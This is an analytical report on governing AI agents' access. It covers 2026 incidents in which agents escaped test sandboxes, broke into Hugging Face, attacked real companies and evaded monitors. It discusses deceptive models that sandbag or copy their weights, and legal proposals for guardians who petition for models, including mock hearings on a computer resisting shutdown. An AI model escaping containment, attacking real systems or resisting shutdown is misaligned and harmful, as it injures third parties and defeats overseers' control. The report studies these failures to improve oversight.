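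When OpenAI replayed a small set of the incidents to check the repairs, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, although OpenAI gave no figures and warned that a model does not always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay. OpenAI judged all the cases the safeguards missed to be of low severity. In one of them, commands on the model's machine had stopped responding, and the model tried to end every process it had permission to end. The attempt timed out, but if it had succeeded, it could have ended whatever else was running there under the same permissions, so "low severity" seems to describe the outcome better than the attempt.

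OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often. Each such adjustment loosens the restrictions a little, even when nobody thinks of it as a new grant of access, so a committee would want to hear about it.

The episode is good evidence that limited use can reveal what tests miss, but weaker evidence that it keeps the damage small. The model posted to a public site that its operators had tried to block, so the harm was slight because of what it posted, not because its access was limited. The replay has a similar weakness, because engineers checked the repairs against incidents from the same period as those they had built the repairs around. Its success shows that they had fixed faults they already knew about. A harder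 test would use incidents the engineers had never seen.

The company also ran the whole process itself, and it described no preset conditions for pausing the model or bringing it back. In that respect the episode was a sensible response to an incident rather than graduated access under a committee.

### Restoring one workload at a time

In August 2026 OpenAI had a much larger halt to undo. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it had halted its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reach the internet. The halt covered many separate workloads, such as training runs, evaluations and experiments.

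According to OpenAI's post of 18 August, the company first restored a more limited and more secure way for models to run code. It then examined each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed changes first. Work on safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) had priority for the move to better-protected computers. A significant number of workloads were still waiting when the post appeared.

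Restoring access in this way works only if the jobs are properly separated. When two jobs share a service, an agent that breaks into it from the more restricted job may gain the other job's access. OpenAI therefore removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut back permanent privileges, and designed its network controls so that a single break-in would not be enough to reach the internet. Without such work, a committee could decide carefully about each job and still end up giving every job the access of the least restricted one.

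OpenAI applied the strictest rules to Astra, a model that it had not yet released and that took no part in the Hugging Face attack. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, as defined in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. From then on, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It required monitoring of its other leading models only during evaluations and reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

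Astra lost access before it had done anything wrong, because OpenAI could not rule out that it had dangerous capabilities. This puts the burden of proof on showing that a system is safe, as a safety case does.

The company applied similar reasoning to training. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and on 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs to gather more evidence of good behaviour. Small runs can reveal faults using relatively little compute, but a larger model may have faults that smaller ones lack, so evidence from small runs supports a modest increase in scale better than a large one.

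It is unclear how firmly such rules bind a company. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the critical level, and that it had never before paused any part of development over safety. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the whole field will need shared standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Anthropic had made a similar promise to pause training if its models outran its ability to control them, but rolled it back in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

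If a company can drop a condition when it becomes expensive, the condition gives little protection when it is needed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest building some responses into software, attaching penalties to others, and having governments require companies to prepare plans and follow them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give the board its powers by law.

### What a clean record can prove

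A committee deciding whether to widen an agent's access will look at the agent's past behavior. An invented example shows how much the committee can learn from it.

Suppose 60% of the systems that might come before a committee are sound and never commit a fault. Another 30% are careless, with a 1% chance of a fault on each task. The remaining 10% are deceptive and behave perfectly until they have enough access to gain from misbehaving. The committee is assessing one system and cannot tell which kind it is. It sets the system 100 tasks and sees no faults.

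A careless system has a probability of 0.99^100, or about 0.37, of completing 100 tasks without a fault. Sound and patient systems are certain to do so. Under Bayes' rule, each kind's new share is its starting share multiplied by its chance of a faultless record, divided by the sum of those products for all three kinds. The careless share therefore falls from 30% to 0.30 × 0.37 ÷ (0.60 + 0.30 × 0.37 + 0.10), or about 14%. The same calculation gives the other figures.

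| Kind of system | At the start | After 100 clean tasks | After 500 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60% | 74% | 85% |
| Careless | 30% | 14% | Under 1% |
| Deceptive but patient | 10% | 12% | 14% |

The clean record is worth having because it makes it less likely that the system is careless and more likely that it is sound. But it also raises the probability that the system is deceptive in the same proportion, so a sound system remains exactly six times as likely as a deceptive one, however many tasks the committee sets.

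A committee would learn less than this from real records. The calculation assumes that someone notices every fault. If the monitors miss half of them, the careless share after 100 apparently clean tasks is about 21% instead of 14%. The calculation also assumes that the chance of a fault stays the same, but an agent that has only worked with saved pages has had no opportunity to mishandle a live account.

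Nobody knows what share of real systems is deceptive, and it may be far below 10%. Experiments cited by Stix and colleagues give some reason to think it is above zero. In these experiments, leading models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable the mechanisms overseeing them, and tried to copy what they took to be their own weights to another server. Stix and colleagues add that a deceptive system could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which would make every other assessment of it unreliable.

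Supporters of graduated access reply that a committee can use evidence other than behaviour. OpenAI's monitoring already includes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a detector clears 95% of sound and careless systems but only 20% of deceptive ones. If it also clears the system with 100 clean tasks, the chance that the system is deceptive falls from 12% to about 3%, which no number of further clean tasks could have achieved.

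The result depends entirely on the detector's accuracy, which OpenAI did not report in its August post. A developer could also spoil the detector by training a model until the detector no longer flags it, because the training might remove the signs of deception but not the deception.

Evidence about the safeguards avoids some of these difficulties. Stix and colleagues expect that companies will need to assume a deceptive system has passed their tests, then check whether their safeguards would hold against it. Testers can play that system and try to defeat the monitoring. If they fail, the committee has some evidence that the monitoring works, even though it still doesn't know whether the real system is deceptive.

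The other part of the reply is to cap the possible loss at each step. If an agent can spend at most $10,000, a 12% chance that it is deceptive means an expected loss from deception of at most $1,200. Raising the limit to $100,000 raises that figure to $12,000, and more clean tasks will not lower it. Before agreeing to the increase, the committee therefore needs some other evidence or a correspondingly larger benefit. It should also judge each increase as though the agent might misuse it at once, because a patient system loses little by waiting for a larger limit.

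Caps work well for money, computing time and the number of messages an agent may send. They don't work for a credential that opens an entire network, or for access that would let a system copy itself elsewhere, because nobody knows the maximum harm either could cause. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority for decisions like these, which may be irreversible, and accept a simple majority for the rest. But a larger majority can't replace missing evidence. Under her rule, the project goes no further if the technical team cannot make the safety case.

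## The case for a trust or guardian with standing to petition

A company can usually abolish an oversight committee it sets up, and the committee hears mostly from the company's own staff. Supporters of a trust want the people who control a system's access to have legal duties, so that a court can hold them to the conditions they set. A developer could adopt a trust without a right to petition, or the reverse. A trust can mostly work under existing law, but a right to petition conflicts with the rule that courts hear only legal persons.

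### What a trust adds to a committee

In an ordinary trust, a settlor hands property to a trustee, who manages it for a beneficiary. A grandmother might leave shares with a lawyer to pay for her grandson's education. The lawyer becomes the legal owner of the shares but can't use them for her own benefit. Her duty of loyalty forbids her from putting her own interests, or anyone else's, ahead of the grandson's. Her duty of care requires her to manage the shares as a prudent person would. If she breaches either duty, the grandson can sue, and the court can remove her or make her repay the loss.

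Company directors also owe duties of loyalty and care, but mainly to the company. A committee of directors that connects a doubtful model to the internet because customers are waiting may have made a poor decision without breaching any duty.

A trust needs property, so a promise to consult the trustees would not create one. The developer, as settlor, could transfer a copy of the model's weights, money for storage and computing time, and the cryptographic keys that open the model's connection to outside networks. Engineers who wanted to widen that connection would then need the trustees' keys as well as their manager's approval.

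Property is also hard to take back from a trust. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training in February 2026, but a settlor that has given up the power to revoke a trust cannot reclaim the property just by changing its mind. If the company later fails, its creditors normally cannot reach the property either. The disadvantage is that thieves would have a second copy of the weights, or a second set of keys, to target.

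The duty of care would be harder to enforce. When a trustee loses money on shares, a judge can compare her with prudent investors. Nobody has comparable experience of letting AI agents onto the internet, so judges would probably defer to any trustee who had taken expert advice.

### Trusts without a human beneficiary

English courts have held since the early nineteenth century that a private trust needs a beneficiary who can enforce it. An AI system cannot be one, because the law treats it as a thing. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that AI systems are objects, with no rights or duties, wherever the law has ruled on the matter. If someone left money in trust for a chatbot, the trust would ordinarily fail and the money would go back to the estate.

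The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most US states have adopted in some form, addresses the same problem for pets by allowing a trust for an animal's care. The person who creates the trust names someone to enforce it, or else the court appoints someone. This enforcer can sue a trustee who misuses the money. The trust ends when the animal dies, and the court can return any money beyond what the animal needs. When the hotel owner Leona Helmsley left $12 million in trust for her dog, a New York judge cut the sum to $2 million.

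A purpose trust has no beneficiary. If the purpose is charitable, a public official such as the attorney general enforces it. For other purposes, some places require a named enforcer, and under the Cayman Islands' special trusts law of 1997, only the enforcer can sue. The Uniform Trust Code limits most non-charitable purpose trusts to 21 years.

A trust for an AI model could borrow from both designs, although neither fits perfectly. A stored model does not die, so the trust would need a fixed end date or a charitable purpose such as research. The amount of funding would also be harder to set than for a dog, whose upkeep a judge can work out, because a model could always use more computing power.

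The choice of purpose matters even more. Suppose the trust exists only for the good of the model, and the model would do better with wider access. Trustees with undivided loyalty would then have to press for that access even if the public bore the risk. A child's lawyer argues for the child in much the same way, but the lawyer doesn't also judge the case. The trustees could instead have the purpose of preserving the model and allowing it only the access that evidence shows to be safe. A separate guardian could then argue for the model. (Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust governs the company rather than a model.)

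### Standing for things that cannot sue

In 1972 Christopher Stone, a law professor, argued in "Should Trees Have Standing?" that courts should hear claims on behalf of forests, rivers and other natural objects. He had in mind a pending case in which the Sierra Club, a conservation group, was trying to stop Disney from building a ski resort in California's Mineral King valley. The Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the club lacked standing because it had not claimed that the resort would injure its members. Justice William Douglas cited Stone in his dissent and would have let the valley sue in its own name.

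Stone proposed guardians for natural objects, like those courts already appointed for people unable to manage their affairs. He set three conditions for a thing to hold legal rights in the full sense. It must be able to bring a case, if only through its guardian. The court must count the injury to the thing itself, not just to its owner. And any award must benefit the thing. Critics doubted that a guardian could know what a natural object wants, but Stone answered that people can tell easily enough when a lawn needs water.

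The guardian of an AI model has more evidence to consider than the guardian of a river, because a model can make requests in words. But the guardian has less reason to take these requests at face value than a physical sign such as a brown lawn, even though words seem easier to interpret. The developer's training shapes what a model writes about itself, and a different question may produce a different request.

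Lawrence Solum considered this question for AI in "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences" (1992). He first asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, and discussed two objections. A court might have no way to make it pay for its mistakes, and it might lack judgment in situations its instructions didn't cover. Insurance could help with the first. He then asked whether an AI could claim constitutional rights for itself. He thought people would have good reason to treat it as a person if it behaved in the right ways and cognitive science showed that its inner workings were relatively similar to a human mind's. Solum wrote long before modern machine learning, and *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) finds limited guidance in his work on how to put the idea into practice.

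*Do Androids Dream?* (Hubbard 2011) proposes a more definite test, which would give legal personhood to an artificial entity with three capacities. It must be able to interact with its environment and to think and communicate in complex ways. It must have a sense of self and care about achieving its own life plan. And it must be able to live in a community with other persons, based at least on mutual self-interest. Many current systems arguably have the first capacity, but an examiner would struggle to tell the second from a good written imitation.

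New Zealand avoided such tests in 2017, when its parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, Te Awa Tupua, in a settlement with the Māori of the river. Two guardians act and speak for it, one nominated by the government and the other by the iwi (tribes) with interests in the river. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) cites the river among several examples of lawmakers granting legal status to serve a practical purpose rather than to recognise consciousness or will. Alexander and colleagues argue that the legal person in such cases is, strictly, an organisation tied to a group of people, with rights and duties concerning the river, rather than the river itself.

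On that reading, a legislature could create an office to speak for a model without deciding whether the model has an inner life. But a guardian who asks for too much would do more harm with an AI agent than with a river, because the agent may get access that nobody can take back, whereas the river would get cleaner water than it needs.

### The mock hearings on BINA48

In a mock hearing at an International Bar Association conference in San Francisco on 16 September 2003, the lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt argued for BINA48, a fictional computer whose owner, the Exabit Corporation, planned to disconnect it. BINA48 sought an injunction to stop the company from "killing" it by turning it off. The hearing assumed that computers would have human-level intelligence by 2020.

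The Law Gazette reported the arguments the following week. Counsel for the computer said that a machine intelligent enough to show initiative deserves rights. Counsel for the company replied that a computer can only simulate feelings. The audience, sitting as the jury, voted for the injunction, but the acting judge, Joseph McMenamin, overruled them.

The judge ruled against BINA48 because no legislature had given the computer standing, and he doubted very much that a court could do so on its own (Terasem Journals, 2006). In the interest of fairness, he suspended his order so that the computer's lawyers could appeal, and Exabit could not turn it off in the meantime.

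Rothblatt argued for the same computer at a second mock hearing, in Florida in December 2005. BINA48 now claimed that disconnection would be battery, that Exabit had caused it emotional distress, and that the company had violated its constitutional rights. One judge, David Silverman, would have denied standing until voters' views of machine consciousness had shifted enough to change the law. The other, Anthony Dutton, would have granted the injunction because nobody could be sure whether the computer was conscious, according to Terasem Journals. He would have let Exabit return to court to seek a temporary shut-off if it had evidence that BINA48 was breaking the law or deliberately harming the business.

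In another mock ruling, the judge could not tell whether BINA48 was conscious or competent to assist in its own case, so he appointed three AI experts to examine it. Both sides could also hire their own experts and would exchange reports before a hearing. If the court then found that BINA48 was not conscious or not competent, it would dismiss the case.

These were mock cases with an invented computer and invented facts, so they have no authority as precedents, but their details are still useful. When BINA48 wrote to Rothblatt for help, it said it could pay her because it had earned more than $10,000 online in its spare time. By 2005 it also claimed to have moved its program from California to Florida, where it filed the new case. The fictional computer got its hearings by using the money and network access that a cautious keeper would withhold. A real system should be able to make a request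 to a guardian without money or network access.

### A possible petition procedure

No developer or court has a full procedure of this kind, but the precedents suggest one. A guardian would file each petition. The request could come from the model, through a recorded channel or a regular interview, or from a researcher or user who thinks a restriction is wrong. Letting each run of the model file its own petition would be unworkable, because thousands can be active at once and a user could tell any of them to ask for something. The guardian would ask the model the same question several times in different words before treating the answer as a stable request. To keep the guardian from ignoring awkward requests, the procedure would require it to list the ones it did not file and explain why.

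The guardian would also need access to the monitoring records and the right to hire outside testers, because otherwise its petition would contain little more than the model's own account of itself.

The burden of proof should fall on whoever wants the step that is harder to undo. Storing weights costs little and leaves the choice open, so a developer should have to justify deleting them. For the same reason, the petitioner should have to justify a first connection to the live internet. The table applies this rule to five kinds of request.

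| Request | Who must make the case | What happens until the decision | The most the panel should grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a model that the developer wants to delete | The developer | The weights stay in storage | Preservation, with no right to run |
| Resume a paused run | The petitioner, with a new safety case | The run stays paused | Resumption under tighter monitoring |
| Read more of the live internet | The petitioner | The existing access continues | Named sites, for one task, with an expiry date |
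| More money or computing power | The petitioner | The existing limits continue | A capped amount |
| Correct the record of an incident | The petitioner | Any restriction based on the record continues | A new finding, and a review of the restriction |

McMenamin's suspended order would be a bad model for the second row because it kept the computer running during the appeal. That made sense only because the lawyers treated turning it off as death. If the weights are safe in storage, keepers can stop a run at once, hold the hearing afterwards and resume the run if the guardian wins. Dutton's exception would also work better reversed, since an owner who needs a court's permission for a temporary shut-off may get it too late.

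A guardian could take part in this procedure without any change in the law. The developer could sign a contract with a charity or a law firm, promising to consider its petitions and to keep the weights while a deletion case was open. If the developer broke the promise, the guardian could sue as a party to the contract, and the court wouldn't have to decide what the model is. But the contract would bind only its parties, and they could agree to change it without anyone else's consent, so much would depend on how independent the guardian was.

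### Public support for standing

Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, asked American adults how the law should treat AI that can feel pleasure and pain, assuming such AI existed. They recruited 1,069 people through Prolific, an online survey service, using its representative sample. They excluded eight who failed a multiplication question meant to catch inattentive respondents, leaving 1,061.

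The respondents rated, from 0 to 100, how much the legal system protects the welfare of each of nine groups and how much it should. They then said which groups include at least some "persons" and which should be able to sue in at least some cases. The last two columns show the share who accepted or leaned towards each statement.

| Group | Protection now | Desired protection | Includes persons | Should be able to sue |
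|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 62 | 94 | 91% | 91% |
| People outside it | 39 | 68 | 80% | 71% |
| Unions | 50 | 68 | 75% | 82% |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | 54% | 67% |
| The environment | 40 | 85 | 54% | 61% |
| Non-human animals | 41 | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| People of the next 100 years | 34 | 70 | 64% | 44% |
| People of the more distant future | 25 | 63 | 62% | 41% |
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | 33% | 35% |

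Sentient AI came last on both legal questions. Yet respondents wanted it to have about twice the protection they thought it had, and slightly more than they wanted for corporations. Two-thirds would still let corporations sue. People apparently don't base standing on how much protection something deserves, and may see it more as a practical tool for organizations that do business.

Liberals were more likely than conservatives to favour protection and personhood for sentient AI, but the two groups did not clearly differ on standing. Martínez and Winter also cite a survey of 500 law professors across the English-speaking world, in which only slightly more than a third saw a reasonable legal basis for giving sentient AI standing.

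The survey offers little direct evidence about the petitions a model might make today. Its respondents had to assume that the AI could feel, and they answered before chatbots such as ChatGPT were widely used. Martínez and Winter also asked about lawsuits, not about a guardian petitioning a committee. Support for a guardian might be higher than support for lawsuits, since fewer than half of the respondents would let animals sue, yet people can already go to court to enforce a trust for a pet.

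### What Anthropic promises its models

Some of Anthropic's existing practices resemble parts of this procedure. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), the company promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or makes significant internal use of, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will interview it about its development and use and record any preferences it has about future models, though the company does not promise to act on them.

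Anthropic gives several reasons, including that users and researchers value old models and that models might have interests of their own, which it calls the most speculative reason. It also wants to make models less likely to misbehave to avoid being replaced. Whether a right to petition would make such misbehavior less likely is a separate question from whether a model deserves that right.

In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users attached to a particular model. The company then wrote a standard interview protocol and published a support page.

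Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. Staff suggested a blog, and the model agreed. The model was to publish a weekly essay for at least three months. Staff read each essay and post it by hand, without editing, and have set a high bar for refusing one. Paying users can still talk to the model.

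This is probably the closest thing so far to a successful petition for access. The model got a way to reach the public, and a person approves and posts each item, as at one of the middle steps of a graduated scheme. The request was also easy to grant, because Opus 3 dates from March 2024 and is far weaker than current models. Anthropic chose the questions, proposed the remedy and decided the outcome, and it acknowledges that a model's answers can depend on the context of the interview and on how much the model trusts the company.

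Anthropic has not promised the same to other models. Its *Model deprecations*, as of early December 2026, still refers to the commitment to keep weights and says the company hopes to make past models available again. By then the company had retired eight models that year, including Opus 3. It gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model.

Anthropic also makes promises in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document it uses to train Claude. The Decoder reports that the version dated 21 January repeats the pledge to keep the weights of deployed models for as long as Anthropic exists. That version also sets out aims, such as seeking Claude's feedback on major decisions that affect it and giving it more autonomy as trust increases. But it puts safety first. Claude is not to undermine human oversight during the current period of AI development,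 so it may object to a restriction but not get around it.

All of these promises depend on the company's goodwill. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the constitution does not specify who must approve changes to it. He would like the company to commit to consulting the latest Claude Opus model about any change and to announcing publicly when it overrides the model's view. The promise about weights lasts only for the lifetime of the company, so it could end in a bankruptcy, when a buyer might see no reason to pay for storing old models. A trust that held the weights and some money would cover that case.

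### The dispute over personhood

Many people will object that there is no settled evidence that AI systems have interests to protect. Baeyaert writes that AI has no interests, which makes formal legal status hard to justify. Anthropic says only that it is uncertain about the moral status of its models. Treating AI systems as if they had interests may also do harm. The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* warns that talk of Claude's wellbeing and possible consciousness could be a problem, because some users already suffer psychological effects when they take chatbots for conscious beings.

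Brensing replies that a legislature need not know whether an AI system is conscious before giving it legal status. Corporations hold property and go to court without being conscious, and an AI system's status could be limited and revocable. This is a good argument for hearings and preservation. Researchers have an interest in keeping old models even if the models have no interests of their own, and an incorrect incident report is worth correcting no matter who notices the error. The argument gives much weaker support to wider access, because if nobody knows whether a model has interests, the case for connecting it to the internet has to rest on what people would gain.

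Critics also fear that developers would use an AI system's legal status to avoid liability. Company law often protects the people behind a corporation from its debts, and a developer might similarly blame a legally separate AI for the harm it caused. In an exchange that Brensing describes, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that US law might already let an autonomous system operate through a limited company, since the rules for forming one do not explicitly require a human. Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, answered in 2017 that such companies would help people evade responsibility and hide illegal activity.

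Brensing's own proposal would put each AI system in an operating company with a restricted purpose. A holding company controlled by people would own the operating company and remain ultimately liable. Baeyaert would likewise allow only limited recognition and leave final liability with people. A right to petition requires even less legal recognition, because asking for access doesn't require the power to own property or sign contracts. The trust could still shield a developer from liability in a subtler way. After an accident, the developer could argue that it had acted reasonably because independent trustees approved the access. The trust's terms, or preferably a statute, should specify that approval does not reduce the developer's liability.

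Nadia Banteka, a law professor at Florida State University, proposes an "inverted scale" in which the more autonomous, aware or intentional an AI system is, the fewer legal rights and duties it should have. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, a forum post whose title misspells her name, illustrates the reasoning with an attack on a power grid. If more autonomous systems had fuller personhood, and so shielded their developers more from liability, a developer would be liable when a simple model told a user how to bring down the grid but not when an autonomous model brought it down by itself. Developers would then have a reason to release the more dangerous kind. Under the inverted scale, the developer is liable for the autonomous model and has a reason to test it thoroughly.

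Her scale conflicts directly with tests like Hubbard's, under which complex thought and a sense of self count in favour of rights. The post objects that her approach could permanently deny protection to a system capable of suffering, and would show the most capable systems that the law offers them only ownership or deletion. It also asks who would be liable when the developer is bankrupt, unknown or itself an AI.

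A petition procedure can give both sides much of what they want, because the right to petition is separate from what the panel may grant. Every model could have a guardian and a hearing, with stricter limits on new access for more capable systems. Stix and colleagues already recommend narrower permissions for more capable models on safety grounds. The procedure would not satisfy anyone who thinks a conscious system has a right to more than a hearing, but a committee can decide about internet access without settling that question.

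Some US states have refused AI personhood by statute: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law forbids government bodies to recognise personhood in an AI system, a body of water, a plant or an animal, so it would presumably rule out an arrangement like the Whanganui River's. It would not necessarily rule out a trust, since the trustees and the enforcer are people and the model needs no rights of its own. Utah residents can already leave money in trust for an animal, even though the law denies animals personhood. But the statutes that allow such trusts refer to animals, so a settlor who wanted to protect a model would have to use a general purpose trust, which has a time limit, or persuade the legislature to add models to the list.

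## Whether network restrictions held in 2026

Committees, trustees and supporters of isolation all rely on barriers that keep agents off networks they have no permission to use. Several of these barriers failed in 2026, at OpenAI and at companies that test models for Anthropic and Meta. Some agents broke through a barrier, and others used a connection that people had left open by mistake. In two cases, the run continued after staff received a warning.

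### The breach of Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, asks a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system, and OpenAI had turned off the models' usual cyber safeguards to measure their full ability. According to its disclosure of 21 July and later updates (OpenAI, 2026), the agents had no direct internet connection and could install software packages only through an internal service that fetched them. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the research model did most of the damage.

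OpenAI's August technical report describes a training task on 8 May that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the agent had no permitted way to reach. The agent kept working for a long time and tried to get out through the package service, but failed. Within days, other agents were using the same service to leave one another notes asking for missing files. By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in the service and reached the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden connections at about that time. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the technical report, the team did not halt the work or tell its superiors.

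OpenAI had another chance to intervene on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move around the network. They advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had taken administrator control of the service on 26 June. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service, and staff investigating the outage discovered how far the agents had got. OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it knew about. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, so the repaired barrier had held for about a day at most.

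Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find answers to their test. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

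Hugging Face noticed first, stopped the attack on its systems, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's next alert, on 19 July, concerned odd activity inside its own network. On 20 July, OpenAI staff connected the two events and stopped the tests, 12 days after the agents had returned to the internet and 55 days after they first reached it.

Stopping the model completely took even longer. By 23 July, OpenAI had received reports that every job using the research model's family had been shut down, but it then found another saved version in use, which it shut down on 29 July. Even a developer that holds every copy of a model can lose track of which ones are running.

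OpenAI believes the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but an alert had already reached staff on 27 June and they let the run continue, so an earlier warning would have helped only if they had responded differently.

### Anthropic's four evaluation incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August it found a fourth, from January. The same outside partner had built all the tests. As Anthropic explained in its later assessment of the four cases, every prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to break out of anything.

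The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic found them only through later searches. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public site from which programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its instructions, and deleted some of the company's records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

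In the remaining case, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real, but it usually continued attacking when Anthropic reran it from points in the same session.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It has since withdrawn that description and now speaks of biased reasoning and recklessness. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 session to make the evidence of a real target clearer, the model still attacked, and it stopped attacking only when the evidence left no doubt. The configuration mistake explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked real systems there.

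Anthropic says the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned, which is surely right. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records from the rest afterwards.

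The company then tested its newer monitors on the old incidents. Monitors that can block an action before it happens caught them reliably. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, the most serious of the four runs, because the model's reasoning described the targets as simulated.

Meta had the same problem with a different partner. In early August it disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured the test, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

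### The British test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave the models it tested internet access. They were supposed to attack a practice network, known as a cyber range, and leave real systems alone. They again ran without their usual cyber safeguards. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

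One model used real outside accounts and placed attack code on the public internet. OpenAI, whose models were among those the institute tested, reported that this setup never worked and that the model did not need it to complete the task. On 28 July the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detection. Nobody has published how long the activity had gone on before the institute detected it, but the response was much faster than OpenAI's in June and July.

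This case is the most like supervised access as a committee would grant it, because someone had decided that the models should be online and had set limits on what they could do there. It is also one of the few cases with a measured rate: about 8% of runs included at least one forbidden action. If that rate held for other tests and the runs were independent, a developer would have about an 82% chance of seeing at least one such run in 20. Developers repeat cyber tests many thousands of times, so they should plan for forbidden actions as a routine occurrence.

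### OpenAI's incident of 20 September

In August OpenAI announced two 30-minute limits that address cases like that of 27 June. One is for raising an alert, and the other is for ruling out a false alarm before a pause. Under the new rule, the staff on call need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they had looked for a reason to stop it.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before the summer, the monitoring had focused on OpenAI staff's use of advanced models and on the company's largest training runs, and had left out some other work in which models used tools.

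A month later an agent got past the strengthened defences. During training, it was asked to identify someone from biographical details and clues in a blog post. It had a stored copy of the web but was not permitted to use the live one. When its search tool returned unrelated results, it tried to contact other search engines directly and failed. It then found a gap in the network filtering and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Business Standard, the agent tested the connection by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions.

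The monitoring worked well, raising an alert within about 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it about three minutes later, according to גינזבורג (2026), in *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, a report on the Israeli news site ynet. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, which led to confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

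| Stage | OpenAI's rule | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| From suspicious activity to alert | 30 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| From alert to human acknowledgement | No separate limit | About 3 minutes |
| From acknowledgement to stop | 30 minutes, unless staff prove a false alarm | About 2 hours 30 minutes |

The rule covers likely breaches of a critical boundary, which presumably include a live connection from a run that should have been offline. If so, staff exceeded the second limit by about two hours. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, and questions to a chatbot do little harm. The delay would have mattered more in July, when the agents took less than 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator control over several groups of machines. Stopping them after two and three-quarter hours would have interrupted that attack, but they would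 have had time to copy some credentials.

OpenAI's safety case for the training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet and monitoring detected it, but the stop failed, so detection protected nobody. Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November, should fix the mechanical part of this problem, though it would not have settled the doubt about whether to use it.

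### Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October

The cases Anthropic published on 9 October were milder but harder for a committee to deal with. The models mostly had permission to use the live web, and were limited by instructions about what to do there and by restrictions on their tools. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude submitted real forms, exploited a flaw in a university's server and obtained public data that normally costs money. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

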